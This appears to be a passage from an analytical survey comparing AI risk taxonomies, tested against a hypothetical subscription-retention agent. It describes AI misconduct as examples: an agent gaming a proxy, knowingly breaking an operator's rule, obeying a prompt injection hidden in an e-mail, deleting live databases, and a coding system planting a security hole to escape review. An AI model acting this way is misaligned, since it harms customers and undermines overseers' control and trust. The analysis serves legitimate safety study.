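Version 2 is a clear case of proxy gaming, which falls under rogue AI. The company wanted loyal customers but measured cancellations, and making customers feel guilty reduces cancellations without making them loyal. But it seems odd to call an agent rogue for pursuing exactly the target it was given, and any competent review would have added the obvious fix, a limit on messages. A sensible test is whether ordinary care would have revealed the loophole. Here it would have, so organizational risk is the better class. The case for rogue AI would be stronger if the agent had found a loophole that no reviewer could have expected.

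Version 4 finally fits a class, rogue AI, though none of that class's four mechanisms quite describes it. The agent's goal hasn't drifted, it doesn't seek power, and it doesn't hide the violation, which appears in its written reasoning. Proxy gaming comes closest, but it usually exploits something the instructions left out, and these instructions explicitly prohibited pestering people.

Version 3 could even be classed as rogue AI. The paper introduces that category with the example of Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that began posting hateful tweets within a day of its release in 2016 because internet trolls had taught it to. If Tay's behavior counts as a failure of control, so does that of an agent that follows instructions in a stranger's e-mail.

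Version 5 doesn't clearly fit any of the four categories, because no safeguard failed. Version 6 fits the mechanism behind racing, though the label "race" suits it badly because a newspaper and a gym that write to the same customer aren't rivals. Hendrycks and colleagues compare racing to carbon emissions, where each party's reasonable choice adds a little to a harm they all cause together.

### A private person's careless instruction

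Suppose someone tells a personal agent to free up space on a laptop, and it deletes ten years of family photographs. Neither malice nor competition caused the deletion, and the user is an individual, not an organization with a safety culture. Yampolskiy's scheme covers this case directly, as a mistake after deployment. The 2023 scheme has no equivalent category because it covers only mistakes made by organizations.

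Hendrycks and colleagues come close to discussing careless instructions from users in two passages. They write that recklessness can be as dangerous as malice, but their example is a research team that openly releases a model which others could turn into a weapon. They also recommend that AI systems refuse open-ended requests such as "make as much money as possible" until research shows that fulfilling them is safe. This would keep systems from acting on some careless instructions, but it puts the duty on the developer. Their liability proposal does the same, on the grounds that developers and providers may be best placed to reduce risks when an AI system fails to act as its user intended.

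One could therefore classify the loss of the photographs as an organizational risk and treat the developer as the organization that should have made deletion reversible. This makes sense for a product sold to millions of people, some of whom will give careless instructions. It makes less sense if the user turned off a confirmation step the developer had provided. Classifying the case as rogue AI would be worse, because it would treat a vague instruction as evidence about the aims of AI systems.

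### Whether racing belongs on the same level

The paper presents its four sources side by side, but in its own examples racing is often an earlier, less direct cause of the harm. Competition hurried Ford, which then sold a car with a dangerous fuel tank. In a chapter on how the risks connect, Hendrycks and colleagues imagine an AI race that leads a company to save money on information security. As a result, a model leaks and a malicious person uses it. Three of the four sources contribute to that harm, and racing is the furthest removed from it, so calling racing a proximate cause is hard to defend in such cases.

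The stories overlap in a similar way. The story about malicious use begins with a leak from a company, and the one about organizational risk ends with terrorists, so either could have illustrated the other source of risk.

Still, racing can also cause harm directly, not only through the other three. In the story of the automated war, better procedures in one country would not have removed the pressure to automate, and competition could cause mass unemployment even if every company ran its agents well. Organizational failures can also happen without a race, as Challenger and Chernobyl suggest. The paper's other example, an anthrax leak from a Soviet laboratory in 1979, is less convincing because the laboratory was military and part of the Cold War rivalry.

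Whether the mixed levels are a problem depends on how the division is used. Hendrycks and colleagues say they want sources that "warrant intervention", and a policymaker can intervene against racing and bad security at the same time. Someone counting incidents would have to record the background pressure separately from the failure closest to the harm. Otherwise, two coders could correctly put the Pinto case in different categories.

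### From catastrophes to everyday harm

Hendrycks and colleagues made the scheme for catastrophes that threaten whole societies. The classes can keep their names when applied to everyday harm by AI agents, but they need different thresholds. Malicious use has to include a company that harasses a few hundred customers. The organizational class has to include operators, although the paper's advice is mostly for AI developers, and a shop with five employees won't follow the parts about appointing a chief risk officer or keeping an internal audit team.

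Layered defences, by contrast, also work well for small operators. A small operator can cap the number of messages, require approval for unusual ones and watch for complaints. It can also keep backups, but these are a separate layer only if the agent cannot delete them; PocketOS lost its backups together with its database.

The rogue AI class changes most. Its definition refers to systems far more intelligent than people, so no retention agent qualifies, however many rules it breaks. The mechanisms in the class don't require that level of intelligence, since even a program steering a boat in a video game can game a proxy. Everyday harms are therefore better classified by mechanism, without the word "rogue", which suggests rebellion when the system may only have been given a badly chosen target.

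Later versions of the scheme move some way in this direction. Hendrycks's 2025 textbook, *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society*, keeps the four sources and their causes. It doesn't claim to cover every risk, and it leaves many present harms, including harmful malfunctions and breaches of privacy, to other writers. *Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, on the book's website, describes rogue AIs more mildly, as systems that "may outperform humans in many tasks".

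The textbook also loosely matches the four sources to its later chapters, though Hendrycks calls the match imperfect because many risks cut across them. The chapter for rogue AI puts proxy gaming under robustness, along with inputs designed to fool a model, and puts deception and power-seeking under alignment, which concerns a system's goals. An agent that exploits a carelessly chosen objective therefore no longer falls under the same heading as one that deceives its overseers.

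## The 2025 division into misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks

An agent that breaks a rule it has noted fits awkwardly into both earlier schemes. It fits more naturally into Google DeepMind's April 2025 scheme, which separates risks partly by whether the AI system knew it was causing harm.

The scheme comes from *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, the company's plan for avoiding harm severe enough to damage humanity as a whole. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means a system that at least matches 99 percent of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. The first author is Rohin Shah, who had defended the word "accident" against Krueger, and his co-authors include Allan Dafoe, who co-wrote the 2019 essay. They write that the division applies to harms from AI in general, so it is fair to apply it to a retention agent.

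### Grouping by countermeasure

In **misuse**, a user intentionally gets an AI system to do harm that its developer doesn't want, as when a hacker uses one to attack a power station. In **misalignment**, the system knowingly causes harm against the developer's intent. For example, it might give confident answers that it knows are wrong but that pass human checks. A **mistake** is a short series of outputs that directly causes harm without the system knowing that it would. For example, an agent that runs a power grid might cause an outage by overloading a transmission line that it doesn't know needs maintenance. **Structural risks** come from the interaction of many people, organizations or AI systems, so that no single change would have prevented the harm.

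The division is meant to group risks that similar measures would reduce. Shah and colleagues think which measures would work depends above all on which actor, if any, has bad intent. A developer can guard against malicious users by vetting customers, training the model to refuse harmful requests, watching for suspicious ones, and protecting the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. If the system itself may be misaligned, the developer first tries to train it better. The developer also limits its access and monitors it closely in case the training fails, as with an employee who may be a saboteur. Mistakes involve no adversary, so testing and other ordinary safety engineering should work. Structural risks often need new norms or institutions, which a developer can't create alone.

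Developers can use monitoring and limits on access against both misuse and misalignment, watching the user for misuse and the system for misalignment. The areas can combine in one event, such as when a misaligned system recruits a malicious person to help it smuggle out a copy of its weights. In that case, Shah and colleagues would use the countermeasures for both areas. They say their four areas are not a categorization, since the areas overlap and don't cover everything.

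### What it means for a system to know

The line between misalignment and mistakes depends on what counts as a system knowing about a harm. Shah and colleagues look at the reasons for a harmful output, which avoids the question of whether machines have beliefs in the human sense. An **intrinsic reason** is a factor that the system could in principle predict, so it must be present in the system or its training. An **extrinsic reason** lies in the system's surroundings. If a harm has an intrinsic reason that the designers would not endorse, Shah and colleagues count the system as having "known" about it.

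The paper's example of an extrinsic reason is a joke about death. The joke would normally be funny, but the user is at a funeral and nobody has told the system. The joke is a mistake because the funeral is external to both the model and its training.

A system can know something in this sense without being able to put it into words. Researchers can train a probe, a small classifier, on the numbers a model computes internally. If a probe could detect the factor in those numbers, the reason is intrinsic. Shah and colleagues compare such knowledge to unconscious biases, which affect what people do even if they couldn't describe them.

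This broad sense of knowing moves some familiar problems into misalignment. A model that rejects loan applicants from a minority too often is misaligned if part of it changes the evaluation based on the applicant's protected status. A sycophantic model, which tells people what they want to hear, is also misaligned. In an experiment the paper describes, a user asked a model to assess an argument and mentioned liking or disliking it, and the model's assessment agreed with the user's view 80 percent of the time. This is likely because people rated agreeable answers more highly during training and because part of the model infers what the user thinks. Both problems would be accidents in the 2019 scheme.

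The definition also covers a system that, in effect, deceives itself. Suppose a developer rewards a trading system for profits and penalizes it only when someone catches it trading on inside information. Training might produce a system that "honestly" treats its illegal trades as legitimate. It would still be misaligned, because its training led it to make those trades.

One advantage of this approach is that nobody has to prove a motive. Another is that people can, in principle, find an intrinsic reason by examining the model and its training. If overseers knew everything the system knew when it produced an output, and always judged that output correctly, no misaligned output would get past them. Shah and colleagues call this informed oversight and base much of their plan on it. They don't claim that anyone can achieve it yet, least of all with a system more capable than its overseers. Informed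 oversight also wouldn't reveal the funeral, or a user's plan to commit a crime, because those facts are outside the model.

Misalignment is a very mixed class. Shah and colleagues summarize it as the case where the AI is an adversary, but it includes a biased loan model, which is hardly an adversary. A lender can compare rejection rates between groups, and the model won't try to hide the difference. Shah and colleagues worry most about a system that has a long-term goal people don't share, knows this, and deliberately takes power away from people to achieve it. In one scenario, a developer rewards a coding system for the number of its changes that go into use, and the system learns to aim at getting changes accepted instead of writing good code. Once the developer trusts it with more permissions, it plants a security hole that lets it release code without review. The developer needs to restrict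 and monitor a system like that even while it appears to behave well. If countermeasures define each class, it's odd to put this system in the same one as the loan model. Shah and colleagues partly deal with this by separating examples with short-term goals from those with long-term ones.

It is also hard to tell whether an AI system knew that its output was bad. One system took a joke for serious advice and suggested adding glue to pizza to make the cheese stick. Shah and colleagues call this a mistake, but if a probe had shown that the model recognized the joke internally and passed the advice on anyway, the same output would have been misalignment. The classification can therefore depend on access to the model's internals. Operators who rent a model from an outside developer usually lack that access, as do researchers who sort incidents from news reports.

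Agents complicate this further because they can gather information themselves. The system that told the joke couldn't have found out about the funeral, but the agent in charge of the power grid might have been able to open the maintenance log. If it could have looked and didn't, the definition doesn't settle whether the harm was a mistake. Knowing why it didn't look would help. If its training rewarded speed over checking, there is an intrinsic reason for the harm, and "mistake" seems too generous a label.

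### Why mistakes and structural risks are out of scope

Shah and colleagues deal only with misuse and misalignment in the rest of their plan. They leave out structural risks because each one tends to need its own solution, often after a wider political debate. Their examples of structural risks include people losing their sense of achievement as AI does more of their work, and humanity gradually handing political and economic decisions to AI systems.

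The detailed discussion defines structural risks a little differently from the summary, as risks that nobody intends and that develop slowly enough to leave, in principle, plenty of time to respond. The two definitions give different results for fast interactions between many agents. Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, mentions the possibility of an "agent bank run", in which many financial agents withdraw money at the same time and a bank runs short. This is structural under the summary's definition, because no single agent's restraint would prevent it, but not under the longer definition, because it could be over before anyone had time to respond.

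They leave out mistakes for a different reason. They say safety engineering has already made severe harm from human mistakes extremely unlikely, and they expect it to work about as well on mistakes by AI. They admit that such harm is unlikely partly because so few harms count as severe. They add that where people already defend against attackers, those defences should also stop mistakes. They see two main exceptions. An AI system doing research might invent a dangerous technology without realizing the danger, and armed forces under competitive pressure might deploy unreliable systems where the stakes are extreme. Their remedies are to make systems more capable, keep them out of the most dangerous settings, check actions automatically before they take effect, and deploy in stages.

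It seems right that ordinary safety engineering could prevent most of the mistakes behind the everyday harms agents do, but it is less clear that it will. Merlin Stein, of the UK's AI Security Institute, cites mistakes by agents in commercial use that deleted live databases and exposed the records of hundreds of thousands of patients. He blames tools that let agents take irreversible actions. He mentions these cases only briefly and doesn't investigate them, but the PocketOS deletion fits his explanation. Standard precautions such as narrower permissions and protected backups would probably have saved most of the data.

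The difficulty is getting people to take these precautions. Shah and colleagues expect safety engineering to reduce the risk as long as people keep applying it to AI. *AI as Normal Technology*, a Knight First Amendment Institute essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, gives historical reasons to doubt that they will. Narayanan and Kapoor are optimistic about safety engineering, but they list industries, including garment-making, meatpacking, steamboats and mining, in which companies neglected safety for years because other people bore the consequences. In their account, this kind of race to the bottom on safety ends once regulation makes the companies bear the consequences themselves.

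Agents are getting more opportunities to make serious mistakes. Stein studied public tools that developers connect to agents, and found that tools for changing things, rather than reading or analysing them, rose from 27 percent of usage in November 2024 to 65 percent in February 2026. He measured usage by downloads, so the figures show which tools developers obtained, not what their agents did with them.

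Mistakes by AI also differ from human mistakes in how they are distributed. Suppose a hundred companies each have a clerk who reads a notice from a bank, and each clerk has a 1 in 100 chance of misreading it. If the clerks err independently, about one company gets it wrong, and the chance that all of them do is practically zero. Suppose instead that all hundred companies use the same model, which misreads 1 notice in 100, depending only on the wording. The average is still one error per notice, but 99 notices in 100 cause no errors and the remaining one causes a hundred at once. A test that measures only the average error rate would give the same result for the clerks and the model. Stein raises the same concern about misalignment, because a fault in a widely used model spreads to every agent built on it. Staged deployment would help, provided that the companies don't all move to the next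 stage on the same day.

### The retention agent again

| Version | Area in the 2025 scheme | What the answer depends on |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The operator orders harassment | Misuse | The developer objects to harassment |
| 2. The operator sets a target and no limits | Misalignment, or a mistake | Whether the agent can tell that its messages hurt people |
| 3. An outsider hides an instruction in an e-mail | Misuse, on a wide reading | Whether someone other than the user can misuse a system |
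| 4. The agent breaks a rule it has registered | Misalignment | The developer wants agents to follow such rules |
| 5. The agent sends a reminder to a bereaved customer | Mistake | Nothing the agent could read mentions the death |
| 6. Thirty companies send three messages each | Structural risk | No single company could have prevented the harm |

Version 5 now fits naturally, since it is almost the same case as the joke at the funeral, though making the agent more capable wouldn't help.

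Version 2 is harder to classify. The agent's messages work by making people feel guilty, and a language model that can write them presumably represents internally that they upset people, so the harm isn't explained by a missing fact about its surroundings. Version 2 is then misalignment, despite the company's careless target, as long as the developer didn't want a model that harasses customers. If a simpler program tried fifty ready-made messages and kept using the most effective one, customers could receive exactly the same messages, but the harm would be a mistake because the program would have no information about guilt.

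On either reading, the classification leaves out the operator's part in the harm, because it has no area for people who mean well but give a bad instruction. Shah and colleagues trace misalignment either to developer training that rewarded the wrong thing or to a goal the system learned that fitted the training but produces bad results in new situations. That makes version 2 a problem for the developer to solve with better training, although the operator could have solved it far more easily.

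In version 3, the outsider clearly has bad intent but isn't the user. Shah and colleagues define misuse as something a user does, and compare their definition to an older one that also covers people who compromise someone else's AI system. Stein puts prompt injection under misuse. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists compromised agents separately from misused and malfunctioning ones, but gives one set of controls for all three.

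If the aim is to group risks by what reduces them, prompt injection should at least be a separate kind of misuse, because it needs different countermeasures. Vetting customers is a good way to keep criminals from using a model, but it does nothing about version 3, because the outsider never opens an account. Training the model to give its operator's instructions priority over anything it reads, a method that Shah and colleagues mention, would help more, as would requiring approval before the agent sends messages in bulk.

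### When the developer and the operator want different things

Misuse, misalignment and mistakes all refer to what the developer wants. This makes sense in a plan for developers, but harm that the developer intends falls outside all four areas. Suppose the retention agent's developer also owns a billing service and has trained the model to steer companies towards it. The agent recommends the service in its reports, and the operator switches and ends up paying more. This isn't misuse, because no user asked for it, and it isn't misalignment, because the developer wanted it. It also isn't a mistake, because the model was trained to do it, or structural, because the developer could have prevented it alone. Version 1 would fall outside the four areas too if the developer sold its model for harassing people.

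Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, avoid the gap by counting misuse by an AI system's designers as well as its users. They call the group whose goals a system is supposed to share the "alignment target". The target may be the designers, the users, all of humanity or some other group, so a claim that a system is misaligned has to specify which target is meant.

Adding the user to the definition wouldn't be enough. Narayanan and Kapoor describe misaligned AI as acting against the intent of its developer or user. By this definition, if the agent in version 1 behaved well and refused to harass anyone, it would be misaligned, because it would be acting against its user's intent.

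In a more realistic conflict, an operator might tell the agent never to mention that customers can cancel for free. The developer has trained the model not to mislead people, so when a customer asks, the agent tells her the truth. To the operator this looks just like version 4, because the agent knowingly broke a rule, but to the developer it shows that the training worked. An incident report could cover both cases by recording whose instructions or wishes the agent went against, instead of only calling the agent misaligned.

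### Similar headings with different remedies

If countermeasures determine how to group risks, people who believe in different countermeasures should arrive at different groups. Narayanan and Kapoor discuss accidents, arms races, misuse, misalignment and systemic risks. Apart from arms races, these headings are close to Google DeepMind's, even though Narayanan and Kapoor propose different remedies.

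Shah and colleagues try to prevent misuse mainly by keeping dangerous capabilities away from bad actors. Narayanan and Kapoor think that training a model to refuse can't be the main defence, because whether a request is harmful often depends on facts the model doesn't have. For example, a request for a persuasive e-mail can look the same whether the e-mail is for marketing or for stealing passwords. An attacker can also divide the work into steps that each look innocent. Narayanan and Kapoor would put the main defences downstream, where the attack happens. For fraudulent e-mails this means filters, safer browsers and training for recipients; for biological weapons it means screening purchases of materials. Their later essay, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, adds that restricting models means relying on a single chokepoint.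 They argue that this would gain a few months at most, because models that anyone can download are only months behind the best ones.

Narayanan and Kapoor also put the primary defence against misalignment downstream, and it is largely the same as the defence against misuse. A bank that can withstand criminals who use AI is better protected against a misaligned AI system that attacks it. If this view is right, a taxonomy that groups risks by countermeasure should merge misuse and misalignment. Narayanan and Kapoor keep them separate because their causes differ.

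How risks are grouped therefore depends on who is acting and which remedies they expect to work. Google DeepMind can retrain its models but can't install a bank's filters, so whether the user or the model is the problem matters much more to the company than to the bank. The proposed remedies partly overlap, however, since Google DeepMind's plan includes using AI to strengthen society's defences, and Narayanan and Kapoor agree that alignment has made language models less harmful.

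This reflects a disagreement about how capable AI will become and how people can control it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect that AI systems won't be meaningfully more capable than people who work with AI, so they think people can keep control through audits, monitoring and restricted access. Shah and colleagues see no fundamental barrier to systems that surpass people, and don't want to rely on human overseers alone. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, rejects the idea that control is sufficient without alignment. If control turns out to be insufficient, the difference between a malicious person and a misaligned system will matter to everyone, because stronger filters might stop the person but not the system.

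Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a system without common sense would fail in less critical work long before anyone trusted it with consequential decisions. The incidents at Replit and PocketOS suggest that some people give that trust sooner, since both agents had the power to delete a live database. But the argument is about catastrophes, and neither incident came close to being one.

### When less misalignment means more misuse

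Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that people probably can't work on misuse and misalignment independently, even though the division puts them in separate groups with separate remedies. A system that doesn't reliably do what anyone wants is a poor tool for a complicated plan, including a criminal one. Alignment makes the system more predictable and useful, including to people with bad aims. They are mainly concerned with future systems far more capable than humans. If such a system is misaligned, it may take control from people, and if it is aligned, whoever directs it could dominate everyone else.

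Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung disagree with some writers who treat this tradeoff as part of the meaning of alignment. Those writers reason that a fully aligned system does whatever its operators want. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that the operators are only one possible alignment target, and that if the target included everyone whose interests matter morally, nobody would be left outside it to harm. They also argue that alignment comes in degrees, so a system could be aligned well enough not to seize power without being a perfect tool for whoever controls it. Whether the tradeoff exists in practice depends on the alignment techniques used.

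The paper covers two ways of shaping a model's behaviour. In learning from feedback, people or other models rate a model's answers and the developer trains it towards the preferred ones. Representation engineering changes a model's internal activity directly, for instance to make it more honest. Someone with enough access can also use either method to make a model less honest or to remove its reluctance to do harm. Anyone who can send a model text can try to use prompts to get around its safeguards, but retraining requires more access, and only the developer can change the internal activity unless the weights are public.

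Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung conclude that some influential alignment techniques plausibly make catastrophic misuse more likely, though they call the matter necessarily speculative. That caution seems right because, as they point out, the good evidence that current safeguards fail to prevent misuse doesn't show that alignment techniques make it more likely. The argument also compares an aligned system with one that is of little use to anybody, and companies are unlikely to sell such a system for long.

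The retention agent is a small example of how the tradeoff could work. If the developer trains the model to obey its operators more strictly, the agent in version 4 is less likely to ignore the rule against pestering, but the agent in version 1 will harass customers more reliably. Training the model not to harass anyone, whoever asks, should help with versions 1 through 4. It wouldn't be a complete solution, because a single message that makes a customer feel guilty can pass for ordinary marketing. The agent would need a record of its earlier messages to recognize the pattern.

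A rule against harassment thus reduces harm in two of Google DeepMind's areas. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung look for measures that would do the same for catastrophic harm. They suggest making models harder to manipulate, having outsiders assess risks before release, clarifying liability, and reducing competitive pressure on developers. A developer that plans for the areas separately could easily undervalue such measures, because it would see only part of their benefit in each.

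## Sorting by who caused the harm, whether it was intended, and when

In the fourth general scheme, which Slattery and colleagues call the Causal Taxonomy, a coder answers three separate questions about each risk: what caused it, whether the outcome was intentional, and whether it occurred before or after deployment. Each question has three possible answers, so there are $3 \times 3 \times 3 = 27$ cells. The scheme has no classes called misuse or misalignment.

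| Variable | Level | Definition |
|---|---|---|
| Entity | Human | A human decision or action causes the risk |
| | AI | A decision or action by an AI system causes the risk |
| | Other | The risk comes from humans and AI interacting, not from either alone, or the source leaves the entity unclear |
| Intent | Intentional | The risk is "an expected outcome from pursuing a goal" |
| | Unintentional | The risk is "an unexpected outcome from pursuing a goal" |
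| | Other | The source does not make the intent clear |
| Timing | Pre-deployment | The risk occurs before anyone deploys the AI |
| | Post-deployment | The risk occurs after training and deployment |
| | Other | The risk occurs in both phases, or the source gives no clear time |

Each risk gets exactly one level per variable. Using a chatbot to write fake news for political gain counts as human, intentional and post-deployment, which is roughly what the other schemes call misuse. The case of the private person whose careless instruction led an agent to delete ten years of family photographs has no obvious place in the 2023 division. In this scheme it counts as human, unintentional and post-deployment, at least if the coder attributes the deletion to the instruction.

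### What counts as intentional

The definition of intent doesn't mention wishes, malice or awareness, so a harm caused by an AI system can count as intentional without anyone deciding whether the system has a mind. The system only needs a goal and some way of predicting the results of its actions. Version 4 of the retention example counts as intentional because the agent's written reasoning shows that it expected its next message to break the rule.

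Side effects also count as intentional if they were expected. Suppose a company sends 100,000 renewal reminders a year, and one in 5,000 reaches a household where somebody has just died. The company can expect about 20 distressing messages a year, though it can't tell which ones they will be. A coder who looks at a single message, as in version 5, would call the harm unintentional, but one who looks at the whole year could call it intentional, because the company expected the total and sent the reminders anyway. This problem can arise in practice because the scheme was made for risks, which are kinds of harm, and people now use it for single incidents too.

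Coding intent for an AI system also requires finding out what the system expected to happen. Slattery and colleagues avoided this question because they were sorting other people's descriptions of risks and coded intent as each document presented it. Someone coding an incident usually has a news report, which may not include what the agent wrote before it acted.

### From eight pathways to 27 cells

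The scheme is based on Yampolskiy's taxonomy, which combines its four causes with two stages, before and after deployment, to give eight pathways. Slattery and colleagues chose that taxonomy because it was simple, comprehensive and widely cited, and defined its categories well enough to use. They coded a sample of risks, looked at what didn't fit, changed the categories and coded again.

They first split the four causes into two variables, one for whether the cause was inside or outside the AI system and one for intent. "Cause" proved too broad, since intent and timing also seemed to be part of a cause, so they replaced it with "actor", meaning a human or an AI. They treated the environment, where Yampolskiy had put cosmic rays, as a kind of actor and eventually made it part of "other". An outside expert then objected that "actor" confused agents with tools, because people kill with guns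 but guns aren't actors, and they settled on "entity".

One of the changes makes the scheme much better suited to agents. In the first draft, a system that became dangerous by modifying itself counted as an unintentional cause, presumably because its designers hadn't wanted this. The finished scheme classifies intent by the goal of whichever entity caused the harm, so harm from an agent's own choices has a separate category. Slattery and colleagues attributed 51 percent of the risks under AI pursuing its own goals against human goals or values to AI acting intentionally, and only 6 percent to AI acting unintentionally.

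Another change made the taxonomy less suited to classifying harms done by agents. The first draft had separate levels for "both" and "unclear" on all three variables. The coders later merged these into "other", because most clearly described risks fitted one of the two main levels and three levels were simpler to use. That was sensible for their documents, most of which focused on language models and gave little attention to agents. But when an operator's instruction and an agent's choice both contribute to a harm, "both" is often the right answer, and it can now be recorded only as "other".

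### What the documents discuss and what people report

Slattery and colleagues searched research databases in April 2024 and retrieved more than 17,000 records. They used machine learning to rank the records by likely relevance, so people had to screen only some of them. The search, reference lists and expert suggestions led to 43 documents, and recommendations up to December 2025 added another 31. Of the 1,725 risks in these documents, the team could code 1,480. Most of the rest either gave too little information or, like a bare heading about regulation, didn't meet the team's definition of a risk.

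As of July 2026, the AI Incident Database has classified 988 incidents by the same three variables. The incident percentages in this table come from its counts.

| Level | Share of the 1,480 coded risks | Share of the 988 incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Entity: AI | 42% | 71% |
| Entity: human | 38% | 28% |
| Entity: other | 20% | 1% |
| Intentional | 35% | 42% |
| Unintentional | 35% | 57% |
| Intent: other | 30% | 1% |
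| Pre-deployment | 13% | 2% |
| Post-deployment | 62% | 97% |
| Timing: other | 25% | 1% |

The figures of 42 percent for AI systems and 38 percent for people are shares of the risks that authors described, not of the harm that occurs. A document that divides fraud into ten types adds ten entries to the count, while one that treats fraud under a single heading adds one.

The largest cell, with 18 percent of the coded risks, covers harm that humans cause intentionally after deployment. The second largest, with 14 percent, covers harm that AI causes unintentionally after deployment. Seven of the 27 cells contain less than 2 percent each. Only eight cells have no "other" on any variable, and together they contain about half of the coded risks. For the other half, the documents gave no definite answer on at least one of cause, intent or timing, so the number of risks coded "other" partly reflects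 how vaguely people write about AI risk.

Two smaller categories matter more for agents. Careless use of a deployed system counts as human, unintentional and post-deployment, a category with 4 percent of the risks. An agent knowingly breaking a rule counts as AI, intentional and post-deployment, which has 5 percent. Only 7 percent of the frameworks cover risks from several AI systems interacting. Some of this low coverage may reflect the date of the search, since after April 2024 the team added only sources that someone recommended.

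Coders very rarely put incidents in "other", partly because a report of a particular event usually contains more detail than an entry in a list of risks. But "other" also covers harm from human–AI interaction, and it is hard to believe that at most 8 of 988 incidents fit that description. The longer description of the entity variable refers to the "main cause", which probably encourages coders to choose either human or AI.

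The project's own tracker also codes incidents from the same database, using a language model. According to the MIT AI Risk Repository's *Incident Overview*, the model tagged about half of all incidents as intentional, compared with 42 percent in the database's own coding. The tracker covers more incidents, and the repository's *Incident Timeline* shows that the intentional share rose every year from 2021 to 2025, so newer incidents could account for the difference. The two codings might also differ on some of the same incidents, and we can't tell from the totals which explanation is right.

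The share of incidents caused by humans also rose every year over that period, which could happen even if agents were causing more accidents. If reported scams rise from 50 to 150 a year while agent accidents double from 10 to 20, the accidents' share falls from 17 to 12 percent. Systems that generate video, voices or images now account for around half of reported incidents, and most incidents attributed to malicious actors are fraud, scams and targeted manipulation. A faked video of a politician is also more likely to make the news than a company's lost records.

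### Where the six versions go

All six versions of the retention example happen while a company is using the agent on its customers, so they are all post-deployment and differ only in entity and intent.

| Version | Entity | Intent | What the coding leaves out or open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The operator orders harassment | Human | Intentional | Whether the model should have refused |
| 2. The operator sets a target and no limits | Human, AI or other | Depends on the entity | Which of them was the main cause |
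| 3. An outsider hides an instruction in an e-mail | Human | Intentional | The agent's mistake about whose instructions to follow |
| 4. The agent breaks a rule it has registered | AI | Intentional | Who could have been watching it |
| 5. The agent sends a reminder to a bereaved customer | AI | Unintentional | The company's decision to send reminders at all |
| 6. Thirty companies send three messages each | Human, AI or other | Unintentional | That many parties had to act for the harm to occur |

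The scheme handles version 4 best. The 2019 division put versions 4 and 5 in the same class, but this scheme gives them different codes because the agent expected to break the rule in version 4 and knew nothing about the death in version 5. The coder doesn't need to know what the developer wanted, which the 2025 division requires, or to stretch the idea of a rogue AI to fit a program that writes to subscribers.

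Version 5 falls in the same cell as the case in which Replit's agent deleted Jason Lemkin's database, though the two have little in common. A backup that would have helped Lemkin would do nothing for the customer, so someone looking for remedies would need to know more than which cell a case falls in.

Version 6 is awkward to code because no level represents many parties acting together. One coder could choose "human" because thirty companies each decided to use an agent, while another could choose "AI" because thirty agents sent the messages. Both choices have precedents, since Slattery and colleagues attributed 65 percent of the risks from competition to humans and 66 percent of the risks from interacting AI systems to AI. The database's coding also lacks a category for multi-agent risk, because it uses a list of 23 kinds of harm and the current list has added that one.

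### When an instruction and a choice both matter

Three careful people could code version 2 in three different ways. The first blames the company for setting a target without limits, and codes the harm as human and unintentional because the company never expected harassment. The second blames the agent for choosing messages that work by making people feel guilty. The agent could predict that effect, so this person codes the harm as AI and intentional. The third chooses "other" because the harm required both the target and the choice of messages.

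The first two coders disagree about both entity and intent even though they agree on every fact. Intent is always relative to some entity's goal, so choosing a different entity can reverse whether the harm counts as intended. This makes statistics on intent less reliable than they look. The statistics on entity are also sensitive to coders' judgment, even when the facts stay the same. If coders moved 100 of the 699 incidents now under "AI" to "human" because a person's instruction seemed to matter more, the AI share would drop from 71 to 61 percent.

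The third coder is probably right by the scheme's definitions, because "other" explicitly includes harm that arises from human–AI interaction. But "other" also includes every risk described without a named entity, so counting it doesn't show how many harms needed both a person and an AI system. Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that many risks come from such interactions and that assigning them to one side is a simplification. They add that the taxonomies they reviewed rarely had a theory of how the interactions work. The entity is coded as "other" in half of the cases of lost human agency and autonomy, a category of harm that depends heavily on these interactions.

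One repair would be to record the human and the AI separately, each with its own intent. Version 2 would then have an unintentional human contribution and an intentional AI one. In version 3, the outsider's contribution is intentional and the agent's is arguably unintentional, because the agent took the task to be part of its job. Version 1 would have two intentional contributions, so an agent that carries out an order to harass people would be recorded along with the person who gave the order. Coders would have more work, and the shares for humans and AI would add up to more than 100 percent. Some schemes made for agents instead sort by where the agent's instruction came from.

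### Harm before release

Yampolskiy didn't define deployment. Slattery and colleagues took it to mean that end users, not just developers, are using the product. This definition works for a chatbot, because few outsiders see its answers until the developer releases it. An agent can affect outsiders much earlier if testers give it an internet connection or working credentials, as happened in the breach of Hugging Face during an OpenAI evaluation.

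Harm of that kind is pre-deployment by this definition, since no end user was involved. The coding is consistent, but it puts an agent that attacks another company during a test in the same phase as a programming error that is in an unreleased model and has hurt nobody. Anyone choosing safeguards for a test would want to know whether the agent could reach anything outside it, but the timing variable records only whether the harm came before or after the product's release.

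Some cases are hard to classify as before or after deployment. Suppose a developer lets the subscription company try an unreleased model on 200 real customers while the developer's engineers watch. The customers receive the same messages a finished product would send, but it is debatable whether the company is an end user or part of the test. Slattery and colleagues concede that developers now release, monitor, retrain and update models in continuous cycles, so the same model can be in use and in development at once.

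Yampolskiy had run into versions of these problems. He thought the line between the two stages was "very blurry" for AI that improves itself, and suggested dividing such a system's life at the point where it reaches human-level intelligence. He also imagined an unsafe system that researchers keep in a laboratory for testing and never mean to release. Hackers, or people who believe that all intelligent beings should be free, help it escape. He classified this case as post-deployment, although nobody had deployed the system. Under the newer definition it would more naturally be pre-deployment, because the system had no end users.

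The two taxonomies also define timing differently. Yampolskiy uses the stage at which a system acquires its dangerous properties, while Slattery and colleagues use the time when the risk occurs. Their example of a pre-deployment risk, a vulnerability due to a coding error, fits Yampolskiy's definition better, because such a flaw usually does its damage after release. In version 4, the agent may have learned from the developer's training to put targets ahead of rules. The origin would then be before deployment and the harm after it.

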